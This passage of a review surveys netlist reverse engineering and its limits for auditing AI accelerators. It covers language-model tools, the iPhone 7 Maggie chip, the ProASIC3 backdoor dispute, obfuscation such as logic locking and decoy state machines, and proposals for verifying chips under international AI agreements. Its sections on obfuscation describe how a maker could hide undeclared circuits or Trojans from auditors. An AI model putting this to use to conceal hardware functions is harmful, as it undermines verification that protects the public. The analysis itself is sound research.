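How LOCA divides the netlist seems to matter a great deal. The researchers tried several standard graph-clustering methods on two controllers, and none led to a success, even with a formal check on every piece. They think LOCA's groups work because each contains everything needed to calculate a register's next value. These results are evidence against relying on dense connectivity alone, but they come from only two small designs and one language model.

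A language model might also do well on public designs because it remembers their source code. To test this, the researchers changed the behaviour of the serial interface in four places. Given the whole netlist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the original in four of five replies and the altered version in none of five. LOCA, using the smaller Haiku model, recovered the altered version in all three attempts. This is encouraging for an audit, since a model can't remember a function that the maker has kept secret.

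LOCA has no library of functions, so it could in principle describe an undeclared function that nobody had thought to look for. However, its best attempt on the DES cipher removed only 39 percent of the operators, and an encryption unit is the sort of block an auditor might want to find.

The largest design that the final version of LOCA recovered was a 4,909-gate serial interface, in one of four runs. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate processor in one of two runs, at about $25 per run. If the cost grew in proportion to size, a block with 56 million gates, roughly the upper estimate for a streaming multiprocessor, would cost about $68,000, which a government could afford. Combining thousands of pieces and proving the whole result correct are likely to be bigger obstacles than cost, and Efe and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs limit the size of design they can handle.

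### Published analyses of AI accelerators

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that analyses the netlist of an AI accelerator, or even of an array of multiply-accumulate units. Such a study may have appeared elsewhere, and companies or intelligence agencies may well have done unpublished work of this kind.

The closest published result is for a single 570-gate multiply-accumulate unit, one of Efe and colleagues' designs. An earlier version of LOCA recovered it in the only run they report, leaving no Boolean operators in the code. RTLREX recovered a related circuit that adds up 13 products, the same kind of calculation an accelerator performs. To check the recovered code against the netlist, which has 830 input bits, Tang and colleagues built an intermediate circuit with a more regular final adder. They proved this circuit equivalent to the netlist, then used algebra to prove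 it equivalent to the recovered code.

An accelerator has far more of these units. The H200 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At two billion clock cycles per second, that would take roughly 250,000 units working at once. Recognising one unit would help to recognise its copies, so the arithmetic may be the easier part of an accelerator to identify. The published results provide much less information about the schedulers, memory controllers and security processors around it.

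Published security checks on accelerators usually start from the source design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys such work and adds a case study of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), whose source code is public. The case study examines one module, which receives configuration requests and passes them to other parts of the accelerator. An automated workflow based on language models listed what needed protecting, proposed a threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Thirty reached other parts of the accelerator, and the other went to an unused address.

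Other hardware in a chip containing NVDLA may block unauthorised requests before they reach this module, so Hasan and colleagues don't claim that every such chip is vulnerable. Their finding is useful to a designer, but it depends on information that a netlist from a finished chip lacks. They knew the module's boundaries, signal names and intended function, and could trace the problem to a particular line of code.

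## How the methods perform outside clean benchmarks

Most of the benchmark scores for these methods come from their inventors, who prepared the test netlists themselves. There is much less evidence about whether other people get the same results, or whether the methods work on chips from real products.

### Attempts to reproduce published results

Karadağ and colleagues tested reproducibility as part of their survey. They gathered 973 papers by searching databases and following citations, stopping when a further round turned up only one new paper. They kept 187 after screening. Only 31 of these had a public artifact, meaning software, chip images or other data. Two papers shared an artifact, which left 30 to test. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each artifact before concluding that it didn't work.

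Five of the 30 were inaccessible and one was only partly available. All 20 of the available tools ran, although 14 needed some adjustment first. The team could test results from 18 papers and reproduced the key results of seven. Most of the other attempts failed because something was missing, such as the original test's netlists or images, the correct answers, or the scoring program.

Karadağ and colleagues express this as 4 percent of all 187 papers, which makes the field look worse than the test results do. Most of those papers came with nothing to test, and some make no checkable claim. Among the 18 testable papers, the rate was 39 percent. That is still poor, but a failure for lack of data isn't evidence that the original result was wrong. The team also didn't contact the artifacts' creators, who may have kept some of the missing files.

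The team couldn't reproduce the key results of eleven papers, including those on DANA, which sorts flip-flops into registers, and GNN-RE, a neural network that labels arithmetic blocks. But Xu and Pagliarini ran DANA on its nine original designs and on 60 others. With clock gating, its average scores on the two sets were nearly the same, so its performance on clock-gated designs is probably real.

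Secrecy makes the problem worse. Published artifacts accompany 10 percent of papers with defence funding or affiliations, 7 percent of those with industry affiliations, and 19 percent of the rest. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency can't independently check a contractor's reverse engineering if the tools and data are proprietary, so it has to trust the contractor. An auditor who hired such a contractor would be in the same position, as would anyone the auditor later had to convince.

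### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a reproducible result may not hold for a real chip. The survey's most general criticism is that almost all netlist analysis methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for chips because the netlist comes from thousands of imperfect images.

Netlists recovered from real chips can contain errors even after careful work. In *Reversing the Clock* (2026), Tommasone, Karadağ and colleagues recovered the netlist and layout of a commercial 450-nanometre chip, which is far older and coarser than any AI accelerator. Several of them work at TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses other firms' chips. They ran simple checks for wires that no gate drives, wires that several gates drive at once, and gates that appear to drive the power supply. Each violation indicated a probable mistake in the images. They corrected the mistakes and repeated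 the checks until the netlist stopped changing.

They then traced the clock signal backwards from every flip-flop. Since every flip-flop needs a clock, a perfect netlist should connect all of them to a clock source. The main clock network they recovered reached 1,290 of the chip's 1,346 flip-flops. The other 56 were spread across 50 small fragments, mostly because the recovery process had broken or wrongly joined wires.

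This was good enough for Tommasone and colleagues, who wanted to understand how the designer had distributed the clock, but it could be a bigger problem for an auditor. DANA, for example, never puts flip-flops with different clocks in the same register, so it would presumably split a register if one of its bits had lost its connection to the clock. Only 4 percent of the flip-flops were affected, but an auditor looking for one small undeclared circuit can't assume that it lies in the other 96 percent.

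The survey also criticises the assumptions that modules are perfectly divided, that logic isn't merged across module boundaries, and that state machines form small, separate feedback loops. Some methods also need to know in advance which wire carries which bit. Developers tried others only on arithmetic circuits, and Karadağ and colleagues warn that these may report nonexistent blocks or take far too long on a complete design.

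Each of these assumptions is reasonable in a first experiment. They matter more when an analyst combines the methods, because one method's output may not meet the next one's requirements. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet automated the whole process and that experts still have to check the intermediate results.

The newest programs, which use language models, avoid some of these assumptions but keep others. LOCA, which Efe and colleagues built to turn netlists into readable code, needs no module boundaries or names. But their test netlists came straight from a synthesis tool, with no recovery errors, a single clock and a known reset state. Even the old chip that Tommasone and colleagues examined can run from either of two clock sources. LOCA's formal proofs don't help with recovery errors, because if a wire is missing from the netlist, the proven code will be wrong in the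 same way.

Most research also stops at word-level structures, such as registers and adders, and Karadağ and colleagues describe the later steps as largely unexplored. For the last step, interpretation, they cite only one earlier study, of a chip in the iPhone 7, and it is one of the seven papers whose key results they could reproduce.

### The chip in the iPhone 7

The iPhone 7 contains a small FPGA that Apple's firmware calls Maggie. People speculated about its purpose when the phone came out in 2016. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) set out to recover the full algorithm the chip runs, to learn how much work a thief would need to do to copy a company's design. They told Apple and the chip's manufacturer, Lattice, about their findings before publication and agreed not to release the netlist.

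The researchers started with leaked circuit diagrams, the phone's firmware and Apple's patents, which indicated that Maggie controls the Taptic Engine, the part that vibrates to imitate the click of a button. These sources also showed which other chips Maggie communicates with. An auditor with a maker's declaration would similarly know a chip's general purpose and connections, but not the details.

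Getting the netlist was fairly easy because a configuration file defines an FPGA's circuit, and software can translate this file into gates. Even so, 36 connections were missing an end, probably because the public documentation of the file format was incomplete. The researchers repaired these by hand once they understood the surrounding circuits.

The netlist had 5,046 elements, including 3,241 lookup tables, 1,342 flip-flops and four multiply-accumulate units. After software had simplified it and split up the more complicated lookup tables, there were 5,496. The researchers then divided the work as follows:

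| Part of the netlist | How they identified it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Automatically, with an extended version of DANA | 118 registers |
| Adders, counters and similar circuits | Automatically, with formal checks | 35 circuits, 692 gates |
| Multiplexers that switch whole words | Automatically | 160 multiplexers, 1,217 gates |
| Communication interfaces | By hand | 5 interfaces, 615 gates |
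| Other parts of the datapath | By hand | 688 gates |
| Control logic | By hand | 631 gates |

Together, these steps assigned 83 percent of the gates to some structure. Klix and colleagues had no copy of the original design, so they couldn't measure how many of these assignments were correct.

The control logic caused the most trouble. Some published tools couldn't read FPGA netlists, and the code for other methods was not public. Looking for small feedback loops failed outright. Of the netlist's 55 strongly connected components, 48 contained three gates or fewer, and one contained more than 5,000. The state machines were so entangled that the researchers often couldn't separate them even by hand.

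The researchers stopped trying to work out everything the control logic could do and instead observed it during normal use. Using a small adapter they built to sit between Maggie and the phone's circuit board, they recorded the signals going in and out. They then fed the recordings into a simulation of the netlist, which showed the value on any wire at any moment.

The simulation showed that the four multiply-accumulate units did almost all of the calculation, each repeating a sequence of operations. The researchers spent many weeks manually tracing the inputs of every operation back through multiplexers and registers to their source. They turned the resulting equations into a short program, whose outputs matched those recorded from the real chip.

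The purpose of the equations was still unknown. A signal-processing expert, who needed no knowledge of the netlist, read the program and recognised it as a motion controller. The controller converts sensor readings into the position of the vibrating part, estimates how that part is moving, and adjusts the drive signal to bring its movement closer to the intended movement. The expert could also identify the individual filters and their exact settings.

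The netlist analysis took months, largely because the researchers had to write much of their own software. They later automated the tracing of operations, which cut that task from several weeks to a few days. They tried the improved workflow on an open-source signal-processing circuit of 1,044 elements. The software assigned more than 95 percent of the gates to word-level structures and recovered the registers perfectly. An expert identified the circuit correctly without being told what it was. The whole analysis took a few days but still required considerable manual work.

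This impressive result covers all four steps from gates to purpose. But the researchers were trying to find out what Maggie does, which is easier than showing that it does nothing else. Their equations describe only the operations that occurred in the recordings, so the method can't rule out a hidden function triggered by an unusual signal. The recordings would not have included that function, and the equations would have matched the real outputs just as well. Some of the gates the researchers never assigned, or some of the control logic they couldn't untangle, might belong to such a function. There is no reason to suspect Apple of adding one.

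### How an accelerator differs

An AI accelerator performs the same basic operation as Maggie on a much larger scale. Maggie has four multiply-accumulate units, while the H200 has about 250,000, by the rough estimate above. Maggie would have about half a million transistors if each of its elements took 100 to build as ordinary logic, which is probably an overestimate. Nvidia's GH100 has 160,000 times as many.

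Some of this difference is only repetition, so the differences in type may be harder to deal with:

- Klix and colleagues translated a file. An analyst with only an accelerator would have to strip and photograph it, and would get a netlist with more errors. They note that their simulation is sensitive to such errors.
- On Maggie, the multiply-accumulate units are fixed parts of the FPGA, so the netlist lists them as such. In an accelerator, an analyst would have to find them among ordinary gates.
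- Maggie always runs the same algorithm. An accelerator runs whatever program its owner loads, so recordings of one program show only a small part of what its control logic can do.
- Nobody could place an adapter between the die and its main memory as easily, because the memory stacks are inside the same package.

The control logic of an accelerator probably wouldn't closely resemble Maggie's either. Klix and colleagues tested their improved tools on six open-source designs. On three signal- and image-processing designs, the tools proved that between 27 and 91 percent of the combinational gates (those that store nothing) belonged to arithmetic operations. On three small processors, the figure was only 1 to 13 percent, partly because processors contain less arithmetic, but Klix and colleagues also found that their datapaths are more entangled. An accelerator has both kinds of circuit, so the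 tools would probably do best on its arithmetic arrays and worst on its schedulers and security processors, where an undeclared function might be more concerning.

### A small audit by AI agents

Klix and colleagues needed months mainly because people had to write the tools and trace the signals. AI agents can now do some of this work. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task that resembles an audit more closely than the usual benchmarks do. The agents got a specification and a netlist that differed from it in eight places, and had to find all eight.

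The design was a crossbar, a circuit that routes requests between several parts of a chip, with 2,072 cells, including 188 flip-flops. To pass, an agent had to write tests that accepted the correct design and rejected every version with a single defect, and it had to demonstrate each defect separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in 9 of 14 valid runs across two versions of the instructions, and typically took 25 minutes. A DeepSeek model passed in 2 of 5.

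Starting from a layout file instead of a netlist made little difference. GPT-6.1-sol wrote its own software to extract the netlist and passed in two of four valid runs, usually in about 37 minutes. In a separate case study, an agent took less than ten minutes to turn the layout of a softmax circuit into code that matched the circuit on every clock cycle. Neural networks use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. The layouts came from design software, so the agents did not have to handle problems found in images of real chips, such as dust and blur.

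The agents could also pass without studying the circuit much. GPT-6.1-sol spent a third of its actions analysing the netlist with the first version of the instructions, but only 2 percent with the second, which described the circuit as a black box and asked for a reference model. With the second version, the agent wrote a model of what the specification required and compared that model with the netlist in simulation. The pass rate was about the same with both versions.

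This approach is sensible for finding ordinary defects, but like a test of a finished chip, it would almost certainly miss a function that activates only on one rare input. The agents also knew there were exactly eight defects, so they could tell when they were done, whereas an auditor wouldn't know how many undeclared functions to look for.

Safety filters stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs on the audit tasks, presumably because the work resembles preparation for an attack. An auditor who relied on a commercial model might need its provider's permission for this work.

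### Undeclared functions in commercial chips

The best-known discovery of an undeclared function in a commercial chip didn't involve a netlist. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA sold by the American company Microsemi for military and industrial use. According to Microsemi's documentation, nobody could read a customer's design back out of the chip, but Skorobogatov and Woods reported that the silicon contained a way to do so, protected by a secret key.

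They considered full reverse engineering too slow and expensive, and noted that it would miss a malicious circuit present in only a small fraction of the chips. Instead, they sent commands to the chip's test port, which manufacturers use to check chips at the factory, and measured how much power the chip consumed while responding. Some of the commands that worked were undocumented. They also found traces of the hidden function in the maker's own design software. The scan took about two weeks.

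Microsemi disputed the researchers' interpretation. In a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said the function was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, and was disabled in all shipped devices. It said that on a chip a customer had programmed, only the customer's own passcode could open the facility, and that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*, Microsemi also said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers hadn't given it the technical details.

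That headline is wrong about the company's nationality. Other reports at the time claimed that China had planted the backdoor, which the researchers had never said. SecurityWeek also mentions that some people were sceptical because the researchers hoped to sell their scanning technology. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the researchers later went through the findings with Microsemi, which confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

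Both sides accept that the chip contained undocumented test circuitry. They disagree about whether it could bypass the customer's security and whether it should be called a backdoor. Skorobogatov and Woods argue that the traces in the design software prove that someone built the function deliberately. That is persuasive, but a test interface would be deliberate too, so the traces aren't evidence of a malicious purpose. Even a perfect netlist would show only how the access worked, not why the maker included it.

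In an audit, a function that the maker hasn't declared may count as a violation whatever its purpose. Skorobogatov and Woods write that most chip makers include undocumented functions for testing and debugging. An auditor of an AI accelerator should therefore expect to find some, and would need a declaration detailed enough to cover them. Otherwise, the audit could produce a long list of violations that are nearly all harmless.

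Physical evidence can reveal circuits that have been deactivated. Tommasone and colleagues combined a chip's netlist with its images and found a complete clock-switching circuit that the designer had deactivated but left in the silicon. The circuit seems harmless, and they don't suggest that anyone was hiding it. But a scan of the test port would probably have missed it, because a deactivated circuit gives no response to measure.

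## Design protections that make a netlist harder to read

Nearly all the test results above come from designs that nobody had obfuscated. Obfuscation, as *Towards Cognitive Obfuscation* (2019) defines it, hides high-level information about a circuit without changing what the circuit does. Karadağ and colleagues left studies of obfuscation out of their survey because these usually tackle a niche problem, such as removing one particular protection. Auditors can't ignore it so easily, because although designers mostly use it to stop others from copying their work, it can hinder an auditor just as much.

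### Why designers protect their chips

Factories for the newest chips are so expensive that many chip companies own none and pay a foundry to make their chips. The foundry needs the design to do this, so it could steal the design, as Liu, Akib and colleagues (2025) point out in *Red Teaming Methodology for Design Obfuscation*. A competitor could also buy the finished product and reverse-engineer it. Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues (2018), in *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation* (FSM stands for finite state machine), cite an estimate that piracy costs chip companies about a billion dollars in revenue.

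Designers who want to keep a circuit secret have a reason to make it hard to read, because the law protects them only partly. According to Azriel and colleagues, the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 allows people to reverse-engineer commercial chips for educational purposes but limits how they may use what they learn. Most industrialised countries now follow the same approach.

Brunner writes that control logic is usually the part of a chip that takes the most time and money to design. Many published protections therefore aim to hide state machines. Nvidia and AMD rely on TSMC to make their chips, so they have the usual reasons to use such protections, whether or not they do.

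### The main kinds of protection

Dasgupta, Paria and Bhunia (2026), in *CIPHR*, review the published methods. The main kinds are:

- Logic locking adds key inputs to a circuit, which then works correctly only if it receives the right secret key.
- Camouflaging uses look-alike cells or connections, so that an analyst who examines the chip under a microscope may misread what they do.
- State machine obfuscation changes the control logic, for example by adding states and transitions, so that its original behaviour is harder to recognise.
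- Redaction moves part of the design into programmable logic, such as lookup tables, which does its job only after someone loads a secret configuration.

Camouflaging, locking and redaction cause different problems for an auditor. Camouflaging can put errors in the recovered netlist, while a locked netlist can be entirely correct and still leave its function uncertain without the key. With redaction, an auditor can no longer rule out a function just because its circuit is missing from the netlist, since a programmable block can perform functions that can't be read from the silicon. The chip's owner may also be able to change the block's function later. The netlist still limits how large and complicated that function can be.

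### Tests with decoy state machines

*Hardware Honeypot* (Brunner, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a protection that adds a decoy state machine to a chip. The decoy doesn't affect what the chip does, but identification methods tend to select it over the real state machine, which the designer also alters to make it less conspicuous. Brunner and her colleagues tested the protection on nine open-source designs with 64 to 1,697 flip-flops each. Brunner's doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich discusses it at greater length.

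One of the two identification methods was a relative of RELIC that picks a single strongly connected component as the likely state machine. On all six designs in this test, the decoy scored higher than the real state machine, so the method would choose the decoy. On most of them, the real state machine also scored lower than some of the ordinary data circuits.

The other method came from Fyrbiak and colleagues' 2018 paper and looks for several typical features of state registers, including feedback and influence on control signals. Brunner and her co-authors tried it on four designs in which it had found every state flip-flop before they added the protection:

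| Design | Flip-flops before protection | State flip-flops found before | State flip-flops found after | Decoy flip-flops found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial interface | 64 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Memory interface | 75 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| SipHash (a hash function) | 794 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| RISC-V processor (one state machine) | 1,598 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 |

Across the four designs, recall fell from 100 percent to 54 percent (13 of 24), mostly because of the memory interface. Brunner counts the protection as successful if the method misses even one state flip-flop, because the analyst will then reconstruct the wrong state machine. That standard makes sense for a designer who wants to keep the state machine secret, but an auditor who found seven of the eight state flip-flops in SipHash would still know where to look, and could perhaps find the eighth by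 hand. The test didn't measure how many other flip-flops the method wrongly flagged, so the effect on precision is unknown.

The protection increased circuit area by an average of 51 percent in the first test and 8 percent in the second. Brunner and colleagues expect a smaller increase on large industrial chips, where state machines are a small part of the design. This seems plausible, but they didn't test any such chip.

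They also assume that the analyst has a netlist and the usual software, but no specification and no examples of the chip's normal inputs. Such an analyst cannot tell a plausible decoy from the real state machine. An auditor would be in a better position, since the maker's declaration might show that a decoy doesn't belong in the design. But because a decoy is an undeclared state machine, the auditor might report an honest maker's copy protection as a violation.

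Brunner's dissertation includes a second protection, which makes part of a state machine's behaviour depend on the exact timing of signals. A netlist recovered from images usually lacks detailed timing information. Brunner tried six versions of this protection on a small example with four states. In five of them, the analysis software recovered the wrong state machine, which in one case had only a single state. The protection failed in the sixth, but she writes that designers can predict and avoid this kind of failure. These results suggest that an auditor with a perfectly accurate list of gates and wires could still misunderstand the circuit.

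Other researchers published an attack on the timing method that Brunner built on. The method's developers replied that the attack would be very slow on a large design if the analyst lacked precise timing information and the designer had added misleading paths. A later study extended the attack to remove such paths.

### Protections that proved weaker than claimed

A 2018 study by Fyrbiak and colleagues examined four well-known state machine protections: HARPOON, Dynamic State Deflection, Active Hardware Metering and Interlocking Obfuscation. The researchers found general ways around such protections using little more than the netlist, although people commonly believed they were secure. In one test, on a serial interface protected with Active Hardware Metering, their software produced a state graph in about two seconds on a laptop, and the researchers could then separate the original states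 from the added ones.

No implementations of the four protections were public, so Fyrbiak and colleagues wrote their own. The original versions might have done somewhat better, although the weaknesses appear to lie mostly in the basic ideas. The researchers also point out that hiding a state machine does little to hide the circuits around it. An analyst may be able to recognise an encryption unit and a communication interface without understanding the controller that connects them. This is encouraging for auditors, since an undeclared function might be recognisable from its datapath alone.

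*Towards Cognitive Obfuscation* argues that these protections had seemed secure in large part because security proofs relied on technical models and ignored how human analysts work. Fyrbiak and colleagues say that nobody has a sound way to measure resistance to reverse engineering, partly because it depends on the analyst. They therefore don't give a score for their own proposed protection, which works on reconfigurable chips. In their test, it delayed an encryption operation by about 452,000 clock cycles. They suggest ways to reduce the delay, but anything close to it would be intolerable in the control logic of an AI accelerator.

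Designers of protections have mostly responded to attacks by publishing new protections. Brunner's dissertation describes several later state machine protections whose developers took the known attacks into account. Liu and colleagues call this pattern a "ping-pong approach". In logic locking, a 2015 attack that used a SAT solver and a working chip broke every earlier method. Researchers then developed locks that resist SAT solvers, and others found new attacks on those.

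*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks needed little computing time to break the recent locking methods it tested. It concludes that attackers have broken, or will break, every method that doesn't rely on provably secure algorithms such as cryptographic ones. The paper's own method withstood the SAT-based and structural attacks, which is some evidence in its favour, but its designers may not be the best people to find its weaknesses.

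Liu and colleagues examined RIPPER, a redaction tool from the University of Florida that replaces logic gates with lookup tables. Two of them, David Kehlet and Nij Dorairaj of Intel, had also co-written the paper that introduced it, so this wasn't simply a case of rivals attacking each other's work. They measured how many different functions a protected circuit could still have from the analyst's point of view. Four two-input tables have 16 configuration bits in total, which allow 2^16, or 65,536, settings. But each table replaces real gates, so all its inputs must matter, which rules out six of its 16 possible functions. Many of the remaining settings are also equivalent, because flipping the output of any of the three inner tables can be cancelled out in the next table. For tables connected in a tree, that leaves:

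10^4 / 2^3 = 1,250 possible functions

A single four-input table also has 16 configuration bits, but for it the number is 64,595. The amount of secret data is therefore a poor guide to how much a protection hides.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an analyst could recognise a protected design. They used a commercial verification program to compare protected versions of three designs with the three originals, and it matched each one only to its own original. Adding extra circuits to one of the designs didn't prevent the match. An auditor with reference designs could probably use this approach to identify which design a protected block came from, but it wouldn't confirm that the lookup tables contain the configuration the maker claims.

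*CIPHR*, from the University of Florida, is in effect a reply, and two of its three authors also worked on RIPPER. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that existing protections tend to leave structural traces that an attacker can compare with known designs. They list eight earlier redaction methods and rate only one as resistant to one such attack. Their new method is meant to remove the traces, and they report that it resists the same attack. They didn't test attacks that use a working chip, because they consider the earlier method that theirs builds on secure against those.

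### Why a failed search is weak evidence

These weaknesses give an auditor only limited reassurance. Researchers broke the published protections because they could study them, sometimes for years, but a maker with something to hide could use an unpublished method. An auditor also has to account for every part of the chip, whereas a thief may profit from reading only some of it.

Dasgupta and colleagues, like the researchers who compared chips with their layout files, trust the designer. In an audit, however, a designer could use the same protection to hide a function from the auditor. Brunner's Doppelganger method camouflages a state machine so that analysts find one function while it performs another. She writes that someone could misuse it to hide a hardware Trojan behind a state machine that looks harmless.

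A failure to find a function is therefore weak evidence that the function is absent. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a chip contains an undeclared state machine, and uses a method that would find one 90 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1 percent:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If the maker has hidden the state machine so well that the method would find it only 10 percent of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that it exists only to about 9 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. Benchmarks on unprotected designs can estimate how often the method finds a state machine that hasn't been hidden, but the auditor usually won't know how well a particular maker could hide one.

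A cooperative maker can solve much of this by supplying the unprotected design. The auditor can then analyse a readable netlist, but must still establish that it describes the chip. Because the factory printed the protected version, the auditor would have to compare the chip with the protected layout, and then prove that the protected and unprotected designs do the same thing. That proof requires the key. Liu and colleagues note that, without it, an equivalence checker will report a locked circuit and its original as different.

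Even with the key, the auditor has to find out whether each chip uses it. The layout doesn't contain the key or the configuration of a programmable block, and either could differ from one chip to the next, as fuse settings do. Camouflaging interferes with the physical comparison because two look-alike cells would both match the file. The auditor would need another way to tell them apart or would have to trust the maker.

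Makers may not want to give an auditor the key. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains the key to a conventionally locked chip may be able to recover the complete design. An honest maker has good reason to fear this, so refusing isn't much evidence of guilt. But without the key, the auditor still couldn't say what the protected parts of the chip do.

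## Proposals for verifying chips between states that do not trust each other

Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI would face all the problems an ordinary auditor does, with fewer ways to work around them. Neither could trust the other's chip makers, and neither would willingly share a design file or the key to a locked circuit. Researchers have written a lot about how such governments could check each other's compliance, but hardly any of it involves netlists.

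*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and sorts their measures into categories. Seven proposals would send inspectors to data centres, six would track chips through production, and three would inspect the factories. Four would use verification features built into the chips, and the same four would also use external devices. Netlist analysis is not one of the categories. The categories are broad, so a proposal might mention it under another heading, but the comparison does not rely on it.

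This agreement between proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people work in the field. Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher, for instance, each co-wrote at least two of the eight proposals. There is still a sensible reason to leave netlists out, which is that most of these researchers want to know what a chip has been used for. They care what it contains mainly because a hidden circuit could defeat a check on its use.

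### Checking a finished chip or building it together

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the fullest discussion of whether rival states can verify a chip itself. They conclude that even a state with extensive resources probably cannot prove that a leading-edge chip is compliant without destroying it.

Taking some of the chips apart, which destroys them, would help only in part. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so the remaining chips could still have been modified. If a state had to modify thousands of chips to gain anything, a random sample would probably include one. But a single modified chip could be enough to leak secret data from a group of chips that work together. If one chip in a data centre of 10,000 was modified, a laboratory that dissected 100 at random would have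 a 1 percent chance of picking it.

Harack and colleagues accept that inspectors can reliably image much older and simpler chips, and they call for research on the practical limit. The experiment by Puschner and colleagues suggests that a laboratory can reliably image newer and more complex chips than Harack and colleagues imply, at least if it can destroy its samples and has a layout file to compare them with.

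Rival states could build the chip together. The designer and the foundry would have to open their work to both governments, but companies such as Nvidia and TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets. Harack and colleagues expect "intense pushback" unless someone develops a way to verify production without revealing those secrets. States could also use simpler chips that inspectors can check after manufacture. These would be slower, and the loss of speed would probably be greatest for AI chips and their network links.

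The report therefore applies what it calls mutual verification of hardware and code mostly to the equipment around the AI chips. Rival states would develop this equipment and its software jointly, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish everything and pay outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors would confirm that a data centre contains the declared hardware and that it is connected as declared, and sensors and seals would reveal later tampering. The inspecting state could then check the software through remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in private key to sign a statement identifying the code it is running.

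Under this plan, both sides see the complete design of the verification equipment, and the owner also shows inspectors the building and its cabling. The owner's models and data stay secret, as do some of the tests the equipment runs. Harack and colleagues say the underlying technologies exist but that engineers would have to build or rebuild whole systems around them. They think that with a serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing within a few years.

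They also concede that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable governments. Remote attestation is reliable only if the hardware that holds the key is sound. If an AI chip signs statements about itself, a verifier therefore still needs to know what is in the chip.

### Chips that log their own activity

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" for verifying rules on AI computing that uses thousands of chips for months. One layer uses security features in the AI chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). A full version of any layer could be enough by itself, and several together would compensate for each other's weaknesses.

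In the on-chip layer, the chip starts only with approved system software and then logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis. Some versions of these features are already common because they are useful for ordinary cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues think this layer could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but they list untrusted suppliers among its severe security problems. A valid signature on a log proves only that someone used the right key, so the log would still have a valid signature if the chip's maker had added a circuit that kept certain work out of it.

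The closest thing to netlist analysis in these reports is an open research problem called hardware design attestation. The task is to check whether a scanned layout of a chip matches the designer's source code. An inspector would presumably extract a netlist from the scan and compare it with the code by formal equivalence checking. This would require an accurate scan and a proof that works at the scale of the circuit, and someone would still have to read the code to make sure it was harmless.

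The maker would have to disclose the source code of any part it wanted checked. Baker and colleagues also want researchers to develop open-source designs for the main security features, and makers to adopt them in leading AI chips. Because a public design contains no trade secrets, the maker could disclose it and perhaps keep the rest of the chip confidential. But an inspector who had verified the security block would also need to know that no other circuit could bypass it, which examining the block alone can't establish.

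Baker and colleagues concede that cheats could probably get around both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. Owners might also have to replace insecure chips already in use. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Quite a few engineers would probably know about an undeclared circuit in a commercial accelerator, so a reward for reporting one might work better than inspecting the chip under a microscope. The reward's effectiveness depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

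### Monitoring fabrication

Inspectors could also follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, because production depends on so few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, would have states accept the risks of chip production only where the chips are subject to monitoring.

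Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to be technically sufficient for now, partly because governments could halt production in the worst case. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could well be the hardest to overcome. Tracking also shows only where a chip went, so it would not detect a hidden circuit.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) consider threats to the integrity of the chip itself, from design through manufacturing. They find that no existing countermeasure provides enough protection by itself. They recommend several layers of defence, with more assurance required for chips where a successful attack would do more damage. For example, inspectors might dissect samples of a processor that holds a treaty's secret keys but accept paperwork for one that controls a cooling fan.

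Because the industry is secretive, Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party verification authorities and ways to share data without exposing confidential details. A chipmaker might well show a neutral body files that it would never show a rival government. That would solve the problem of access, but the authority would still have to search the design for undeclared functions, with the same methods and limits as any other auditor. Their stated aim is to create shared technical foundations for such checks, so the proposal is still at an early stage.

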